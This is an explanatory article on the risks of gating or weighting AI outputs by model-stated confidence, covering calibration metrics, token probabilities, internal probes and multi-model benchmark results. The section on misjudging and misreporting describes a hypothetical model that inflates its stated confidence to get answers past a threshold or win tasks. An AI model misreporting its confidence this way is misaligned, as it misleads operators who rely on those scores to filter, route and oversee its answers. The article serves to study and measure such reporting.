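# Risks of weighting AI outputs by the model's own stated confidence

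## Confidence scores and how they are used to weight answers

A confidence score is a number that estimates the probability that an AI model's answer is correct. Software can act on this number before anyone reads the answer. One example is *Code Review*, an Anthropic plugin with 438,525 listed installs for the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Five reviewing agents (copies of a model, each with its own assignment) examine a proposed change to a program in parallel. Each problem they find gets a score from 0 to 100, and the plugin posts only those that score at least 80, a threshold the user can change. Under the default setting, the programmer sees no comment about a suspected bug that scores 75, and will probably never learn that it was suspected.

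This arrangement works poorly if the scores have either of two defects, which can occur separately. First, only 70 of every 100 findings scored 95 may be real bugs, so the programmer gets far more false alarms than the score suggests. Second, findings scored 75 may be real just as often as those scored 95, so the threshold discards good findings without reducing the share of false alarms.

### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

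*Stated confidence* is a model's own written estimate of the chance that it is right, given as a number ("95%") or in words ("almost certain"). Getting it takes only a prompt. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), gives the model the question and its own full answer, then tells it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Other prompts ask for the answer and the score together. OpenAI (2025), for example, published a code-review prompt that asks for a list of problems, then a verdict on the whole change, then a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the score is ordinary text, the method works on any model, even one whose maker gives access only to its replies.

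A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Token-probability confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, so the model does not have to state a number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.432 and the geometric mean is 0.756. A related score, P(True), also does not require the model to state a number. It is the probability the model gives to the token for "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false.

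A token score reflects how the model spreads probability over wordings as well as over facts, so it is not necessarily a truer measure of the model's confidence than the stated score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. A model can have no doubt about the capital of France and still give each wording a modest probability. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text that preceded them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

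Agreement among repeated samples is a third signal, and it differs from both in that the model does not report it at all. Someone puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts. If eight of the ten answers match, agreement is 0.8. No single reply contains that figure; an observer measures it from outside, at the price of ten answers instead of one. (A model can of course give the same wrong answer ten times.)

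The best signal seems to depend on the task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the signals for one OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did best when the task was to keep only the surest answers. With so few questions, all of these differences fall within wide margins of error. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which covers automated grading of students' short answers with seven models and three datasets, reports that stated confidence was the best calibrated of the signals it tested.

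### What systems do with the score

In the simplest use, the system abstains, either withholding a low-scoring answer or handing it to a person. Microsoft gives customers the example of an invoice that goes to manual review if the confidence for its total is below 0.80. (A field's baseline score is a hybrid of several inputs, according to Microsoft (2026), which says customers should recalibrate their thresholds whenever they switch models.) A system can also escalate questions in a *cascade*, where a cheap model answers first and passes the questions on which it scores low to a stronger one. Where several models answer the same question, confidence can weight a vote, so that an answer at 0.95 counts for more than an answer at 0.60. Confidence can also influence a debate, in which models read one another's answers and may change their own. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that accepts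 a confident claim in a debate also takes on the uncertainty behind it. Finally, a system can assign a task by having several agents state their chance of success and choosing the one with the highest number.

Discarding the least confident tenth of a system's answers requires only that the scores rank the answers correctly. Setting a vote weight or an acceptable error rate by treating 0.80 as "right four times in five" also requires that answers scored 0.80 be right about that often.

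### Measuring a score on 100 answers

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All (mean 0.845) | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.125 |

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. This model is not well calibrated, since only 60% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, here 0.845 − 0.72 = 0.125. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) call average confidence minus accuracy the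 calibration gap, which is negative when a model is underconfident.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Each gap counts as positive whichever way it runs, and each group counts in proportion to its size:

0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.125.

ECE equals overconfidence in this example only because the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Suppose another model gives half its answers at 0.90 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.50 and gets 60% right. Its calibration errors cancel in the average, so its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.10. Real scores often take many values, so evaluators have to sort them into bins (*ConfidenceBench* uses ten of equal width). Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which of two methods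 ranks higher.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a much plainer reading than its name suggests. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, hence 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,104 of them:

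- the 51 right answers at 0.95 each beat the 19 wrong answers at the lower levels (969 pairs);
- the 15 right answers at 0.80 each beat the 9 wrong answers at 0.50 (135 pairs).

Another 663 pairs are ties. So AUROC is (1,104 + 331.5) / 2,016, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties in one number. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasts. For right-or-wrong answers, it is now usually the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.05² = 0.0025, while a wrong answer at 0.95 has one of 0.95² = 0.9025, about 360 times as much. The squared differences add up to 8.25 for the 60 answers at 0.95, 7.00 for the 25 at 0.80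 and 3.75 for the 15 at 0.50. The total is 19.00, so the Brier score for the 100 answers is 0.190.

### A calibrated score that cannot rank

Suppose the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its overall accuracy, instead of using three levels. All the answers would fall into one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE would be exactly zero. But every right answer would tie with every wrong one, so AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate them. For this reason, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report AUROC alongside calibration in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

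*Recalibration* replaces a model's raw confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence on labelled questions (those with known answers). In the example, it changes 0.95 to 0.85, 0.80 to 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.40.

| Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated: 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

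The constant report has a perfect ECE and the worst Brier score of the three. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, accounts for this. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating easy questions from hard ones (the *resolution*), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the original reports that is 0.0175 − 0.0291 + 0.2016 = 0.1900. Recalibration removes the first number. The constant report removes the first number as well, but it throws away the second, which was larger. (The recalibrated row is a best case, since it fits and tests the correction on the same answers. With only 15 answers at the lowest level, a fresh batch could easily give an accuracy some way from 0.40.)

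Some models come close to reporting a constant confidence in practice. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several scores on 10,705 answers, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions, from a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence took only eight distinct values. It had an ECE of 0.07, which looks respectable, but an AUROC of 0.57, which is close to guessing. They also trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The classifier had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88, so someone choosing between the two by ECE alone would have wrongly picked the stated confidence. Recalibration that kept the answers in the same order then cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006. That kind of recalibration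 cannot improve a poor ranking like that of the stated confidence, and this holds for any model, though the sizes of the gaps come from one small model and may well differ for a larger one.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest reports

A *proper scoring rule* is a scoring formula under which reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one, and the proof takes two lines. Let *p* be the forecaster's own estimate of the chance of being right, and *r* the number reported. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

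*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not contain *r*, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, without the square, and the forecaster's estimate is 0.70. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, whereas a report of 1.00 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

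### Misjudging and misreporting

The proof uses two numbers, *p* and *r*, where the tables above have only one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same distinction in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, separating a forecaster's best judgement from the forecast she quotes. Overconfidence can arise in the judgement or in the quoted forecast.

Suppose two models both produce the 100 answers above. The first reports its actual estimates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, which overestimate its chances of being correct. The second has accurate estimates of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 but reports 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 because higher numbers get more of its answers past a threshold. The second model is showing *strategic overconfidence*, which means reporting more confidence than one's own estimate because the higher report brings a benefit. Both models have an overconfidence of 0.125 and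 the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Because their reports and outcomes are identical, no measure that uses only those can distinguish the two models.

Language models do seem to have an internal estimate of their own accuracy that can differ from the confidence they state. Alves and Vermeersch used a trained classifier to find information about correctness inside the model that its stated number did not carry. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt instead of any underlying uncertainty. A gap between the internal estimate and the stated number may simply mean that the model is bad at putting its internal signal into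 words. The gap is strategic only if the higher number is rewarded and that reward explains why the model states it.

The difference affects what an operator can do. Recalibration helps with the first model for as long as its errors keep the same pattern. It helps with the second only while the incentive stays the same. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, the second model may report higher confidence to meet it, and the old correction will no longer fit. A proper scoring rule removes the second model's incentive to inflate its confidence, but only if the model gains nothing from its report besides the score. That condition fails when the report also wins it a task. The rule gives the first model no reason to change its report, because that model already reports its actual estimate and needs a better one.

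## Where a model's confidence score comes from

When a model says it is 90% confident, it generates that number the same way it generates any other text. Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The two methods often give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Confidence written as text

Some prompts ask for a phrase instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that contains a question and the model's earlier answer. The model must choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without reasoning about the choice. Software can then replace the phrase with the midpoint of its range.

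In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied where the stated score comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They copied the model's activations at the token just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer to another question. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Doing the same one token later had no such effect. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has given it, before any request for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment when the request comes.

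That assessment contains more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, whereas the activations just after the answer explained 38%. The additional information may or may not help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because any graded score that drives a yes-or-no decision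 will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). A stated 90% from these models therefore partly indicates that the model will stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

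### Confidence computed from token probabilities

The simplest token score is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as answers get longer. Software usually adds the logarithms instead, which is equivalent. The geometric mean, also called the length-normalised mean, removes this effect of length but can hide a single doubtful token. For example, if a ten-token sentence gives the date of a treaty, and the year has a probability of 0.30 while the other nine tokens each have 0.99, the geometric mean is still about 0.88.

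| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Product of all ten tokens | 0.27 |
| Length-normalised mean | 0.88 |
| Year token only | 0.30 |

The sentence is only as reliable as its year, so a score of 0.88 is badly misleading. Using only the year's probability works well here, but the software has to identify which token matters. That is easy in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter and the software can rescale the probabilities of the listed letters to add up to 1. It is much harder in free text.

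A model can split its probability among wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this split can put a wrong answer first. Suppose the listed choices are "computer" and "television", and a model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "television" 0.35. The wrong choice has the higher score, although the model puts 0.55 on the right idea. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which the split cannot change the chosen answer: the total probability of all unlisted strings must be smaller than the gap between the top two choices. The example fails this condition because the unlisted strings have 0.35 and the gap is 0.05. Even when the condition holds, the raw score of the right answer is too low.

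Reasoning can also make token probabilities less useful as confidence scores. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested open models that answer questions about images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. After reasoning, token probabilities ranked right and wrong answers less well, even where reasoning made the model more accurate. By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be, so a high token probability shows mainly that the answer follows from the reasoning. In one case, the model gave a length as 3 inches when it was 2. The probability of "3" rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended up higher than it had been without reasoning. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained as good a measure of confidence after reasoning, and often became a better one.

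Whether token probabilities or stated confidence ranks answers better depends on the kind of model. In the four models that answered directly, Kumaran found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token-probability confidence and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven comparisons. Most deployed models do not reveal their token probabilities, so many users can only use stated confidence.

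### An accuracy signal inside the model

A model's activations may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than either score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt they asked only for a solution, and in another only for the model's confidence that it could solve the problem. To measure real accuracy, they had the model attempt each problem 50 times and counted its successes.

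They then trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. One probe predicted the success rate and another predicted the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80, even though the model had been asked only to solve the problem, not to state its confidence.

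The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer of the model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result means that the two signals are unrelated, not that they conflict.

Two directions can be perpendicular even if the signals overlap elsewhere, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%.

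The result depends on how one estimates the directions. Miao and Ungar also tried subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. With this method, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, a modest positive relation, when the model only rated its confidence. When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, which is doubtful because that prompt asks for the rating first and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

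To make the model's stated confidence match the internal signal, the researchers used *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. They built the vector by asking the model the same questions under eleven instructions, some to be cautious and others to be self-assured, and averaging the difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence activations. Adding more of the vector raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. For each new question, the accuracy probe supplied a target confidence, and the software added the amount of the vector that would, on average, make the model state that target.

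| Model, on competition mathematics | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | ECE, stated after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, although the figures in their table give improvements of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4 times. The gain is large, but it comes from one set of mathematics problems, and each steered score is an average of 50 sampled ratings. Most of the useful information also comes from the probe, which they had already recalibrated on labelled questions. An operator with access to the activations could use the probe's output directly in a weighting scheme instead of the stated number.

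The probe, too, may measure more than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a conversation, froze it, and tracked its output after the user replied. The output moved with the answer the model kept. A probe trained on single questions could therefore mislead in a debate, where models answer, receive objections and answer again.

### The same answer in the user's message

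Chat models receive text in turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's, where the assistant is the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn contains it. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

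For each MMLU question, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message and then in the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The model had not chosen any of these answers, so an answer counted as its own only because it appeared in the assistant's turn. All six models were more confident in answers placed there. The average gap was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the word scale. (The abstract gives the word-scale gap as "up to 26%", but that figure is an average over models, and the largest gap for a single model was 46 points.) GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

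Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a coherent set of confidences would add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals were 198–315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135–243% for answers in the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced higher totals for answers in the user's turn. The paired prompts also differ in a few other words, such as "your answer" and "the answer", which may account for part of the gap.

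The remedy, which requires no retraining, is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for the rating. On MMLU this cut average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for the word scale. These errors are large partly because the test deliberately had the models rate three wrong answers for every correct one, but the models were still quite overconfident after the change.

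### How far stated and token-probability confidence diverge

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the two scores, covering 30 open models and ten tasks. On the eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that number with the probability of the chosen option. Within a given task, model and prompt, the average correlation was only 0.135, so knowing one score for an answer gives almost no help in guessing the other.

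The correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues averaged each score over a whole task and compared these averages across models, tasks and prompts. But much of this came from mixing models trained to follow instructions, which tend to have high averages on both scores, with base models, which lack that training. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models. A weighting scheme acts on single answers, so the relevant correlation is the one for single answers, 0.135.

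A low correlation does not show which score is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat token probabilities as the truth. They describe stated confidence as a *lossy channel* because if a model rates nearly every answer 9 or 10, the scores don't show the differences between its answers. Newer models are not always better. The correlation fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3, and the spread of stated scores shrank by over 40% in the 14-billion-parameter base models.

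### Prompts, scales and round numbers

The wording around a question can change a model's stated confidence without making it more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested three models by putting a short remark before the question. Praise raised average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks also raised stated confidence. Instructing the models to report their own token probabilities made no significant difference.

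Rewording the request for confidence affects a model's stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded each in turn on four question-answering datasets. Stated confidence scored 0.986 on the paper's measure of robustness when only the answer request changed and 0.913 when the confidence request did.

Models also use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions, so no threshold could separate those answers from one another.

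A scale of 0 to 20 slightly improved every model's metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after adjusting for task difficulty (1 means that no available information is lost). GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95. A scale of 60 to 100 cut its score to 0.69 because confidence reports stayed bunched near the top. Unusual ranges did not stop the rounding. On a scale of 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time.

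The scale also changes what a number means. If software converts a reported confidence of 90 to a fraction of the range, it gets 0.75 on a scale of 60 to 100 and 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Comparing scores from different sources

Suppose a system asks two models the same question and keeps the answer with the higher stated confidence. GPT-5.2 says 95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro says 100, so the system picks Gemini's answer. In Dai and Wang's tests, however, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it said 95, and Gemini was right on only 79% of those where it said 100. On those averages the system has picked the less reliable answer. (The averages cover all questions, and the odds may differ on those where the two models disagree.)

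Scores from one model are also hard to compare when they come from different prompts or methods. If a developer chooses an 80% threshold with the answer in the assistant's turn and later moves the answer to the user's turn, fewer answers will pass. A stated confidence of 0.90 and a token-probability score of 0.90 should count equally in a vote only if answers with those scores are equally accurate on labelled questions.

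An operator therefore has to recalibrate each combination of model, prompt, scale and method separately before a system compares or adds such scores. In the example, recalibration would turn GPT-5.2's 95 into 0.85 and Gemini's 100 into 0.79, so the system would choose GPT-5.2's answer instead of Gemini's.

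## How closely stated confidence tracks accuracy

Language models usually state higher confidence when they are more likely to be right. But their confidence changes less than their accuracy does, so they tend to overstate their chances on hard questions and understate them on easy ones. The size of this error varies widely between models and question sets, so an average over many models is a poor estimate of any one model's error.

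### Findings from 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. These were token probabilities, including P(True), not numbers the models wrote out. That year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as text.

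In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities when chat models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered three sets of factual questions. This is useful for developers without access to token probabilities. But according to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that same year that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to do better.

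Later work supports Tian's ranking for some models and reverses it for others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE, but they warn that the models reasoned in writing before answering, which pushes up the probability of the final answer token. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on a hard exam and found token probabilities better calibrated every time.

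Karmakar and Chatterjee also show that the ranking can depend on how token-probability confidence is calculated. It can be the raw probability of the chosen answer letter or that letter's share of the total probability for all valid letters, and researchers report both under the same name. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, switching between the two changed the token-probability ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, ECE was 0.891 by one method and 0.066 by the other.

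### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues, at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, preregistered their analysis plan, then tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes). On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

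Weighting the paper's per-model figures by the number of questions in each of the six sets gives 81% and 72% instead. The gap is still nine points, so it is more reliable than the two percentages themselves. But the sets differ widely, as these averages over the eleven models show.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law-school admission test) | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
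| HaluEval (judging supplied answers, about half of them false) | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval (guessing a person's age at death) | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern, which they call the *hard-easy effect*. People become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones.

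The logic puzzles show most clearly that stated confidence varies less between models than accuracy does. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models solved 95–97% of the puzzles, while the other seven models solved 29–45%. Average accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups (96% against 37%), but average stated confidence differed by only 16 (94% against 78%). GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time. Software that accepted any answer with a stated confidence of 80% or more would have accepted many wrong solutions from GPT-4o. It might also have rejected correct ones from o3, whose confidence averaged only 82% although it solved 97% of the puzzles.

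These puzzle figures come from 86 questions. The researchers started with 230 and kept only those that every model had answered in a readable form, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

HaluEval is a different kind of test because the models did not produce the answers. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own and asked how likely it was to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96% and Claude Haiku 3's was 89%, though only 52% of the answers were true. The framing may account for some of this overconfidence, given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found about answers that a model takes to be its own. But o3 averaged 54% under the same framing, with an ECE of only 0.02.

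### LifeEval and the difference between reasoning and chat models

Difficulty is hard to study with ordinary question sets because nobody knows exactly how hard each question is. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval for the study to avoid this problem. A typical question describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare it with the model's stated probability without luck affecting the result.

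For the narrowest range, one year either side, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. For the widest range, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Most of this error came from the chat models.

| LifeEval averages | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance that the guess falls in the range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
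| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with the actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed ages about equally well, both close to the best possible average of 56.8%, but they differed in how well they judged their chances of being right.

The researchers also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. If a model guesses as well as possible but states the same confidence whatever the range, each extra point of difficulty adds one point of overconfidence, so the slope is 1. If its confidence falls by as much as its chance of being right, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

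Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.04. The reasoning models' advantage was also limited. GPT-4o, a chat model, was not far behind with an ECE of 0.085, and on the ordinary questions in BoolQ, SciQ and SAT-EN, the average ECEs of reasoning and chat models were within 0.03 of each other. In LifeEval, the difficulty is visible in the question (a range of one year is obviously harder than one of twenty), and reasoning may help mainly when there is such a cue.

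### How noise alone produces a hard-easy effect

A model can show the hard-easy effect without any bias. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model can judge whether a question is easy or hard only roughly, and is correct three times out of four.

When a question seems easy, it really is easy with probability 0.75, so the chance of a right answer is

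0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

The same calculation gives 0.60 for questions that seem hard. A model that reports 0.80 when a question seems easy and 0.60 when it seems hard is therefore perfectly calibrated on this test. The questions can also be sorted by their real difficulty.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.75 |
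| Overconfidence | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The model mistakes a quarter of the hard questions for easy ones and reports a confidence of 0.80 on them. Because a hard question can only be mistaken for an easy one, and vice versa, errors in judging difficulty can only raise the model's confidence on hard questions and can only lower it on easy ones.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the choice of questions. If the same model takes a test with 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones, its average confidence is 0.67 and its accuracy is 0.58. It is overconfident by nine percentage points, the same as in the Berkeley and USC study, even though it has no tendency to exaggerate. Michael and colleagues accept that the difficulty of their questions explains part of their result, but they think it doesn't explain all of it, because a model can also be wrong for reasons it doesn't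 detect.

Noise is a less plausible explanation on LifeEval, where the model can tell from the text how hard each question is. It also doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 3's confidence was so high. A model that couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones could still be calibrated by always stating its average chance of success. For Haiku that was 53%, but it stated 80%.

### ConfidenceBench

The Berkeley and USC study covers models from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench*, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, includes somewhat newer models and ranks them by Brier score. Its 200 questions are split equally among four categories: physical reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered each question three times.

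Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. The authors compare these with a "calibrated guesser", who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence. That guesser scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

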